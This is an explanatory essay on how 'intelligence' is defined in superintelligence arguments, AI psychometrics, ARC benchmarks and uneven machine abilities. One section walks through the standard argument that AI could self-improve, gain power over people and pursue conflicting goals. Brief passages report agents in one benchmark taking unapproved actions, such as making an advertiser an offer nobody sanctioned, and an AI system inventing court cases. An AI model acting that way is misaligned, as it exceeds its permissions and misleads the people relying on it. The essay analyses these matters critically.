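# What "intelligence" means in arguments about superintelligence

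## What do "intelligence" and "superintelligence" mean in these arguments?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Philosophers, computer scientists and the heads of AI companies disagree about whether anyone will build it, how soon, and whether people could keep control of it. Much of the case that it is coming can be summarized as "AI is getting more intelligent, so it will become more intelligent than us." The first "more intelligent" compares newer AI systems with older ones, while the second compares AI systems with people.

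The sentence about AI has the same form as "the tree is getting taller, so it will become taller than the house." The prediction about the tree can fail only if the tree stops growing too soon, because the heights of trees and houses are measured on the same scale. The prediction about AI can also fail if progress stops too soon, but there is a second way it can fail. Whatever improves from one AI system to the next might be different from whatever people have more of than a calculator does, or the two might only partly overlap.

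Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, states the condition using two ordinary remarks, that one AI agent is more intelligent than another and that "she is more intelligent than he". If "intelligent" means different things in these remarks, the word names two concepts. Chen's example of a word whose meaning shifts in this way is "memory", which engineers add to computers but not to people. The fact that computers keep getting more memory therefore doesn't show that they will soon remember more than we do.

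### Vague, ambiguous, multidimensional

People who complain that "intelligence" is ill-defined may have any of three complaints in mind, and the complaints do very different amounts of damage.

A word is vague when it has borderline cases that no fact settles. "Bald" is vague: you can count every hair on a man's head and still have no answer. This rarely hurts an argument, because a man with no hair at all is bald whatever you think about the borderline. In the same way there may never be a day on which AI became as intelligent as people, and a later system could still be well past the blurry stretch. So "nobody can say exactly where human level is" makes a poor objection to claims about machines far above it. (It is a much better objection to anyone who announces the date.)

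A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct senses. An argument that switches between them can fail even if every premise is true in some sense. For example, feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. The mistake is obvious here because the two senses of "light" are so different, but a switch between closely related senses is harder to notice. Chen retells the case of "probability". Around 1950, scholars were attacking each other's definitions of the word, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap concluded that they had been defining two different things: how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run. Carnap thought that no broader concept covered both and that each should have its own name.

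A multidimensional concept, such as physical fitness, has several components and no agreed way to weigh them against each other. Even precise measurements of a sprinter and a marathon runner would not settle which one is fitter. But both are fitter than someone who gets out of breath on the stairs, because both do better on every component. This relation is called dominance. One system dominates another when it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. Dominance ranks systems without any weights, but it holds only for some pairs and doesn't measure how far ahead the better system is.

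### A word for differences between people

For most of its roughly six centuries in English, the word "intelligence" meant understanding in general. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, psychologists began using it for something that people have in different, measurable amounts. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon created the first practical test in Paris in 1905 to identify schoolchildren who needed extra help.

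Within twenty years, use of the tests had so outpaced the theory behind them that in 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring could write that "intelligence is what the tests test". He offered this as a narrow starting point until someone had a better account, but critics have quoted it ever since as an admission that the definition is circular. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) see another problem with it, which is that psychologists made intelligence measurable by setting aside most of what the word had meant to everyone else.

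There is no agreed definition of intelligence. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a collection of about seventy definitions from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and others in their own field. Some define intelligence as the ability to learn, others as the ability to judge well, adapt or solve problems. Legg and Hutter thought that most of them shared a core idea, roughly success at reaching goals across many different environments, and they had based a formal measure on it. The choice of definition may not matter much for people, since those who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. But a machine might learn slowly and solve problems brilliantly, and whether it counted as intelligent would then depend on the definition.

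Chen judges six definitions of intelligence by Carnap's criteria for explication, the replacement of an everyday concept with a more exact one, rather than asking which definition is correct. The criteria are the new concept's similarity to the old one, its exactness, its usefulness for stating general laws, and its simplicity. Zoologists, for example, replaced the everyday concept of "fish", which once included whales and seals, with one that excludes them. The new concept is less similar to the old one, but the change was well worth making. Chen favours defining intelligence as the ability to predict, combined with the ability to benefit from one's predictions.

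This seems a sensible way to run a science, but it creates a problem for arguments about superintelligence. We expect very intelligent beings to invent things, outwit their rivals and see through lies. Those expectations come from the old usage of "intelligence", and a sharper concept gives up some of that usage. If a researcher shows that a system scores enormously high on a new and exact measure, someone still has to show that a high score brings these abilities.

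Calling a plan intelligent says something about how it works and also praises it. Philosophers use the term "thick" for concepts that both describe and evaluate. "Cruel" is the usual example, since it describes what someone did and condemns it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count intelligence among the thick concepts, along with health and well-being. Anyone who defines intelligence is therefore deciding, in part, which abilities deserve admiration.

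The same paper finds such decisions in many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which presumably gives little weight to unpaid skills such as raising one's own children. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the writer Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed instead that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make coffee. A trading program could pass the first test and fail the second, while a household robot could do the opposite. We can't measure which of them is closer to general intelligence until we decide which abilities matter.

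Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that what counts as AGI is a political and social question. That is true of choosing which tasks count, but once the tasks are fixed, whether a machine beats people at them is a question of fact, and so is whether such a machine would be dangerous. Health is also a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, and researchers were still able to establish that smoking damages it.

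### Good's ultraintelligent machine and Bostrom's superintelligence

Most of the literature draws on two definitions. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition now in general use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...".

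They sound alike. They differ on which domains count, which humans the machine has to beat, and by how much.

Good's definition is stricter than Bostrom's about domains. Because it says "all", a machine that outdid everyone at everything except telling jokes would not qualify. Bostrom's "virtually all" includes that machine, which is surely the better choice if the worry is about what the machine could do to us. But "of interest" is open to interpretation, because different people take an interest in different things, so Bostrom's definition still relies on the thick concept. Neither definition settles whether making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is a cognitive performance. Both exclude narrow specialists, and Bostrom notes that a chess program is not a superintelligence, however well it plays.

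The definitions differ on which humans the machine must outperform. Good's machine has to beat the best person at each activity, such as the best mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at diplomacy. No single person comes near that standard. Bostrom's sentence says only "humans", which could mean typical adults or the best experts. Elsewhere in the same book, Bostrom writes of intellects that outperform "the best current human minds" across "many very general cognitive domains", and calls this characterisation "still quite vague". In a 1998 paper, Bostrom had also named the best human brains, and had listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. All these definitions compare the machine with individual minds, so it would take further argument to show whether it would also outdo a research institute or a government with an army.

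Both definitions are least precise about how far a superintelligence must surpass humans. Good writes "far" and Bostrom writes "greatly", and neither gives a unit. Bostrom does distinguish three ways a system could be ahead. It might do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. It might consist of a great many lesser minds that work together well. Or it might think better, in some way that extra speed and extra minds would not make up for. Speed and the number of minds have obvious units, but nobody has a unit for the third kind of advantage.

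Some of this openness is harmless. Good's definition needs no overall score because the machine must outperform humans at every intellectual activity, so there is no need to weigh chess against diplomacy. Bostrom's definition is nearly equivalent in this respect. Someone who thinks intelligence has many dimensions that can't be reduced to a single score can accept both. A critic would do better to question the words "far" and "greatly", or how the definitions are used in an argument.

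### "Superintelligence" in 2025 and 2026

The word "superintelligence" has changed its meaning before. Pearl (2026), in *A Guide to Which AI CEOs Now Say 'Super Intelligence'*, traces it to the nineteenth century, when it meant something like the will of God, or an unknowable force that controls the universe. Science fiction later adopted it, and Bostrom's book made it common in Silicon Valley, but in each use it meant something above humanity.

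By July 2025 the technology company Meta was describing a vision of "personal superintelligence", according to EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump's Order* (2026). A larger change came on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Newsweek, 2026) that the order used federal law's existing definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. Spam filters and film recommendation programs meet this definition. It makes no comparison with human beings, so the questions of which domains, which humans and what margin do not arise.

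The change has some justification. The White House argues, in a passage that Giella quotes, that the leading systems now do much more than copy or automate separate pieces of human thinking, and this is true. But a system can do that and still be worse than us in many domains, and the definition doesn't distinguish the best systems from a spam filter. The motive seems to have had little to do with capability. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026), an Axios report, describes an effort to get away from public hostility to AI and data centres. Trump complained that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, began calling data centres "superintelligence factories". In a YouGov poll that week, 53% thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

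Usage has been inconsistent since Trump's order. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Giella was still quoting the borrowed definition on 6 December, a week after the deadline. Giella also found a State Department page that introduces a programme as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the old term. Ted Lieu, a member of Congress from California, said that Congress would keep "SI" for language models close to "the high bar of super intelligence", which is more or less the older meaning.

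This ambiguity can do real harm. Senator Bernie Sanders called that same week for a ban on superintelligence. Under Bostrom's definition, the ban would stop companies from building something that Giella describes as hypothetical, while under the order's definition it would outlaw spam filters. Someone who has heard for months that superintelligence is already here, and has noticed that nothing terrible came of it, may also decide that the warnings were overblown, even though they never concerned superintelligence in the order's sense.

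Even people who keep to the older sense can use it loosely. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A machine can be a thousand times faster than a person, or a thousand times cheaper to employ, but it can be a thousand times smarter only if smartness is a quantity with a zero and a unit. The claim that it would outperform humans in every field makes sense without such a quantity.

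### The standard argument, step by step

The meaning of these terms matters because of a five-step argument, which different authors state differently. Every step relies on the word "intelligence", but a defender can mean different things by it at different steps. The argument can still work if the ability established in one step is the one the next step needs, or is reliably accompanied by it.

1. AI reaches human level. Here "intelligence" compares machines with people, so someone has to say which tasks count and which people set the standard. A machine that is far ahead at some tasks and behind at others has no obvious level.

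2. AI improves itself. Good's thought was that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than us at all of them would design better machines than we can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. "Intelligence" is now two things at once, the skill that does the designing and the quality that the designs have more of. The step needs these to be the same, or at least to rise together.

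3. AI passes us, and by a wide margin. This assumes that there is a good deal of room above the best human minds, and that being further up continues to make a difference. In some tasks there is none: a perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot be improved on.

4. AI gains power over us. Up to this point "intelligence" has meant capability, which is what a system can do on tasks. Power is the ability to change the world as one aims to, and it depends also on resources, on access, and on who is trying to stop you. The step from one to the other is easy to miss, because in everyday speech an intelligent person is often simply one who gets their way.

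5. AI may have goals that conflict with ours. For this the word has to mean something narrower, namely skill at finding means to goals that are taken as given, or instrumental intelligence. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is about intelligence in this sense. The everyday word is more generous. Many people would hesitate to call a being supremely intelligent if it spent all its cleverness on something pointless or vile, and Bostrom's own list of 1998 included general wisdom. If wisdom includes knowing what is worth wanting, then a machine that met that definition in full would already have sound goals, and the machine in the fifth step would have to be some other machine.

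## Do human intelligence tests measure the same thing in machines?

The standard argument starts with AI reaching human level, and judging whether it has done so means comparing machines with people. Psychologists have spent over a century building tests that compare people with each other, so giving those tests to machines is an obvious shortcut. When OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in 2023, it published the model's results on university entrance exams beside those of human candidates. Other researchers have given language models the Wechsler scale, a standard IQ test.

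A person's IQ score lets us infer a good deal about what else they can do. Whether a machine's score lets us infer as much depends on why the tests work for people.

### From test scores to a general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren with good marks in one subject tended to have good marks in others, and later researchers have found the same pattern in nearly every set of mental tests. They measure it with correlations, where 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.

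Factor analysis summarises many correlations with a few numbers. The simplest version assumes that each score depends on one factor common to all the tests and on something specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with the shared factor. If the factor is the only reason two tests correlate, their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

Suppose that vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.6, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.5, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.4. Write v, a and p for the loadings of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles. Then:

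va = 0.6, vp = 0.5, ap = 0.4

v² = (va × vp) ÷ ap = (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ 0.4 = 0.75

So v is about 0.87, which makes a about 0.69 and p about 0.58. The square of a loading gives the share of the variation in a score that the factor accounts for: 75% for vocabulary, 48% for arithmetic and 33% for puzzles. Psychologists call the shared factor the general factor, or g. (Three tests nearly always fit one factor, because there are three correlations and three loadings to adjust. Four tests have six correlations and only four loadings, so the model can fail.)

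The g factor summarises differences within a population, not an amount of something in a person's head. If everyone's scores on all three tests rose by ten points, the correlations and loadings would stay the same.

IQ is similarly relative. The average is 100 by definition, and an IQ of 130 means doing better than about 98% of people of the same age. Only about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200, and far fewer people than that are alive, so no sample of test-takers could show what performance would earn that score. Saying that a superintelligence has an IQ of 1,000 is meaningless on this scale.

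Psychologists disagree about why the correlations exist. Some think people differ in one capacity that affects all their scores, such as how efficiently the brain processes information. In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the theory that abilities start out separate and help each other grow. Reading builds a child's vocabulary, and a bigger vocabulary makes lessons easier to follow. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) holds that different tests draw on some of the same mental processes, especially attention and working memory, so someone weak in those does badly on many tests. Critics discussed by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that different causes can produce the same correlations, so researchers can't use factor analysis to choose between these theories. Researchers can avoid this dispute by treating g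 as shorthand for the correlations and making no claim about their cause.

The dispute affects whether g could apply to machines. If g reflects a common capacity, a machine might have that capacity too. If mutualism is right, the correlations come from how children develop, and language models don't develop that way. If process overlap is right, the correlations come largely from limits on working memory that people share but a computer may not have.

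### Why a score may not carry over

We infer a person's other abilities from a test score because those abilities go together in people, and the inference fails for anything in which they don't. Someone who can multiply eight-digit numbers in their head is probably good at other kinds of mathematics, but a pocket calculator can do the same multiplication and very little else. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving human tests to AI with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

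Before psychologists compare two groups' scores, they want evidence of measurement invariance. This means that two test-takers with the same amount of the ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. A word problem in English fails this condition for a good mathematician who reads English badly. The usual model of a test question is:

score = intercept + (loading × ability) + noise

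Researchers check invariance in three steps, described in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026). They first check whether the questions form the same factors in both groups. They then check whether the loadings match, because different loadings mean the questions carry different weights in the two groups. Finally, they check whether the intercepts match. The intercept reflects how easy a question is for a given group, so if the intercepts differ, equal total scores don't mean equal ability.

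Most of the research on language models uses personality and attitude questionnaires. In Sühr and colleagues' example, agreement with a statement about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness among 470 people, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in their answers. Over 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, and the trait accounted for about 6%. This isn't very strong evidence, because the runs were all of one model and may differ by little more than random noise.

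*GYROval* (2026) reports a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Such questionnaires often ask about a trait from both directions, for example "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet". People who agree with one kind of statement tend to reject the other (correlations between −0.69 and −0.82), but models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with both (+0.61 to +0.81). In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. They found that the scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and that some correlated negatively with it.

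These results are bad for AI personality tests, but they prove little about intelligence tests, because a habit of agreeing with everything doesn't help anyone solve a puzzle. The evidence on abilities is thinner. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 models text versions of 13 tasks from human psychology. One task was to repeat a list of digits. Models got 75% of nine-digit lists right, against 33% for people. But when the task was to repeat three digits backwards, models managed only 61% and people 96%. (The models could still see the digits, so this was hardly a memory test for them.)

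Some correlations between tasks also differed. For example, digit span and the Stroop task (naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour) correlated at only 0.06 in people but at 0.44 in models. Hou and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the ability each is supposed to involve, such as working memory, and found that these groups predicted the scores of unfamiliar models no more reliably than random groups did. But their direct comparisons of human and model structure were mostly inconclusive. They tested no closed models, and only nine of the models had 27 billion parameters or more, so the results may not apply to the leading systems.

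*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a grid of patterns with one piece missing. People solved 81% of the picture version in an earlier study, while nine volunteers solved about 44% of a version written in symbols. Models did better on the symbols than on the pictures. In another task, searching boxes for hidden tokens, people struggled to remember where they had looked but did almost perfectly when they had a record of their moves. Several models had the full record and still scored close to zero on the hardest picture version of this task.

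The human samples were tiny, but a reversal this large is hard to explain by chance. A test-writer could therefore put people or models ahead by changing the mix of pictures and symbols. School exams show a milder version of the problem. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found only a loose correlation between how easy pupils found a question and how confident models were of the right answer. The correlations were between 0.32 and 0.56 on the best-matching set of questions, and negative on some other sets.

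Measurement invariance is a demanding standard, and human tests don't always meet it. *GYROval* notes that a widely used index of human values fails it between countries, and that the index's creator rejects the strict requirement. It is also unclear how to check invariance for AI, because the check needs a sample from a population and, as Sühr and colleagues admit, nobody has settled what the population of language models is. One leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. So failure to establish invariance doesn't show that human and machine abilities differ in kind, but anyone who infers a machine's other abilities from its test score still needs evidence from machines.

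### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In people, a test of knowledge also gives some indication of how well they learn. If two pupils sat through the same lessons, the one who remembers more is probably the better learner, because both had roughly the same chance to learn. Psychologists call acquired knowledge and skill crystallised intelligence, and the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems fluid intelligence. The two are correlated in people. A language model has read far more than anyone could in a lifetime, so its knowledge is a poor guide to how well it would handle something new.

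The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around this difference in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and ways of learning, the formula is:

intelligence = the average, over many tasks, of generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

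Priors are whatever the system already had that helps with the task, whether it came from evolution or a programmer. Experience is the relevant information the system receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system could copy from its training.

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a game. In this invented example, the game has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and both programs start with priors of 0.1. The program that needs 0.2 of experience scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The one that needs 0.5 scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or 1, so by Chollet's formula the first program is twice as intelligent. Nobody can do this calculation for real tasks, because Chollet defines the terms using the length of the shortest possible computer program for a solution, and no general method exists for finding it. The formula is useful mainly as a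 guide to designing tests.

In *Defining intelligence* (2024), the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai similarly distinguish intelligence from achievement. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve novel goals, and suggest the term "artificial achievement" for a system's success at things it has been trained to do. In their view, most AI benchmarks measure achievement, as school exams do.

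High achievement can be dangerous even in a machine that learns inefficiently. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance. A machine that needed a million years of simulated practice to master law and warfare would be a poor learner by Chollet's standard, but it could still outdo us at both. Efficient learning matters most where practice is impossible, as in scientific research on questions that nobody has answered.

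### The ARC tests

Along with the definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles called ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules involve concepts like objects, counting and symmetry, which people learn as small children. The puzzles are meant to require only basic priors and little experience, so that success depends on generalisation.

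The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes the change in its *Leaderboard* as a move from passive fluid intelligence to adapting in new interactive environments.

AI systems have improved very quickly on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. The best contest entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. Outside the contest, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one test setup. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

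It has become hard to argue that language models show only achievement. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without being trained on the test games. It learned a new skill on the spot by trying a few moves at a time, writing down which rules it had confirmed or ruled out, and consulting its notes.

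How efficiently the systems learn is less clear. ARC-AGI-3 scores account for experience within a game, because they compare the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, but they leave out priors and earlier training. Frieder's system runs on a language model with 176 billion parameters, which learned from an enormous amount of text before it saw any of the games. ARC Prize also publishes the cost of each run as another measure of efficiency. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September at a cost of about $26,000.

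Grid puzzles also cover only part of fluid intelligence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes the same criticism of researchers who use Raven's matrices to represent all of it, since psychologists also count deduction and reasoning about quantities.

Scores also depend on how the test is set up. The standard setup that ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. When the models also kept their reasoning from one move to the next, GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from 70.3% to 100%, and that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with an older model.

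OpenAI has a point, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly, but so does ARC Prize, since models need to be tested under the same conditions to be compared. An IQ test's manual specifies exactly what the examiner should allow, but it doesn't cover whether a machine's memory is part of the test-taker or a piece of equipment.

### A score for general intelligence

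In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to apply a theory of human abilities to machines. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from decades of factor analysis. It puts general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and more than eighty narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their scheme with a standard list of 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and base their ten categories on the rest.

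Each category is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. The paper describes the tasks and gives examples rather than setting a fixed exam, and anyone can grade a system on those tasks.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
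| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues scored models only up to GPT-5, and companies have released much stronger models since. At least one of the scores was debatable even at the time. They gave GPT-5 a zero for adapting to unstated rules, and their example of such a task is a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. But Haznitrama and colleagues found that models did better on card sorting than on the study's other tests, with more of them reaching the human range. The graders may have used a different format, but that would mean the score depends on the format.

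The total also depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points (97%) for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the remaining 70 (40%). Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

The paper compares a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest part. If that is right, a deeper problem with adding up the scores is that the lowest score matters more than the average, and GPT-5's lowest score was zero. The paper makes much the same point about a system that scores 90 but can't store new memories.

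Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. Their main example is a model that keeps everything in a very long text window because it has no lasting memory. They expect this to break down on tasks that take days or weeks. But people write things down too, and the notes in Frieder's ARC system were a successful workaround. Such a workaround should count towards what a machine can do, though it may not show that the machine has the human ability. The AGI score mixes these two questions.

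*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the issue of invariance. Decades of research support the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in people, but this research can't show that the adapted tasks measure the same abilities in a machine.

For arguments about superintelligence, the scale also stops too early. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in the subject, working with Anthropic's model Claude, yet Claude could not have scored higher than GPT-5. The score therefore can't measure how far a machine has surpassed humans. This isn't a flaw in a definition of human-level intelligence, and the paper defines superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words.

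### The case for human tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and build new ones based on how AI systems differ from each other. Such tests might describe AI better, but they would not show whether a machine had reached human level, because that requires a comparison with people, the only population for which we have a century of data on how general abilities vary. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise start from the premise that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence.

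Human tests also cover abilities so ordinary that an AI developer might not think to check them. Most AI benchmarks contain questions that people find hard, while a psychologist's battery includes tasks such as recalling a story after a delay. GPT-5 scored zero on that kind of task, despite a perfect score in mathematics.

A defender of human tests can also give up the claim that they measure the same trait in people and machines. Showing that a machine dominated well-educated adults on a very broad battery of tasks would not require a general factor or measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues themselves accept that comparing models with people on human tests can reveal something about what the models can do.

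This defence works only if the battery of tests includes the abilities that matter. Human tests are short because they rely on correlations between abilities in people. Bar examiners, for example, don't need to check whether candidates invent court cases, since someone who knows enough law to pass will rarely do so. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023. Sühr and colleagues recount that two years later, a US judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

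## Where do human and machine abilities diverge?

In 2026, AI systems helped settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, while leading models miscounted the objects in photographs. No human mathematician has such uneven abilities, so nobody checks whether a mathematics professor can count, but we do have to check this with machines.

### Mathematics

In the most recent result, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in papers dated 4 December 2026. The conjecture is about a four-dimensional version of the sphere. The surface of an ordinary ball is two-dimensional, because two numbers fix a position on it. According to the conjecture, any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere point for point, without tearing, also matches it smoothly.

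GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) uses the function y = x³ to show that a match can have no breaks in either direction without being smooth both ways. The function matches the number line with itself, but the graph of its inverse, the cube root, is vertical at zero. A different match may still be smooth both ways, as y = x is here, so the model had to rule out every possible smooth match for its sphere. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, accepted the argument. The papers also contain a second proof by another route. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026), a research mathematician, recognised in that proof a programme that Morrison had helped to develop, so the model was building on human tools, as human mathematicians do.

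Two weeks earlier, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge had announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a known estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes a joint effort in which Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August, but had made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis says that certain points all lie on one line, and Claude raised the share proven to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) said the company did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. The proof came within four months, whether or not those techniques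 contributed to it.

### Everyday scenes

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. It includes only questions that three people, working separately, all answered correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions when allowed three tries at each, and 27.5% of those about counting.

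Allowing three tries helped the models, but the choice of questions hurt them because the researchers removed those that models had already mastered. Anyone would look less able on a test of only their worst subjects. The result shows that these weaknesses exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use. Results were much better in *Vision Evals* (2026), the software company Roboflow's own test, where Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 89.4% on five visual tasks in November and came first in counting. Su and colleagues did not test that model, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the questions.

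Models do especially badly on tasks that require them to keep looking at an image. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 17 kinds of task, such as following a connected line or comparing small details in distant parts of an image. In July, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Fable 5 led most rankings for reasoning and coding at the time, though newer models have since replaced both it and GPT-5.5.

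Physical dexterity is harder to compare. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers reason like adults than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. But a robot may drop a cup because of its motors or touch sensors rather than the model controlling them. A surgeon with numb fingers would drop things too, and we wouldn't conclude that the surgeon had become less intelligent.

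### Reliability and learning on the job

*CoworkerBench* (2026) tests AI agents on everyday work in an organisation. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks it attempted three times, it solved 84% at least once but only 50% all three times.

The agent solved about half the tasks on every run, never solved about a sixth, and succeeded only some of the time on the remaining third. If every task had carried the same 68.2% chance of success on every run, it would have solved about 32% every time and 97% at least once, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. In half of the tasks with mixed results, the agent did something it was not supposed to do during a failing run, such as making an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved.

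Reliability may be lagging behind ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found uneven performance even on elementary questions, and cites research in which agents' consistency improved more slowly than their accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), however, found in a small sample that the more accurate agents were also more consistent. Its agents succeeded on 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%, whereas people who succeed that often are usually confident that they will.

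An employee can learn from a mistake on Monday and avoid it on Tuesday, but a language model normally can't, because its training ends before it starts work. Developers give it notes instead. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested a system that stores lessons from its failed attempts. Over eight separate runs of 89 computing tasks, the number it solved every time rose from 23 to 43, a large improvement, although the lessons came from the same set of tasks. Learning a job also involves picking up things nobody wrote down, such as which customer needs a phone call.

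### Differences of degree and differences of kind

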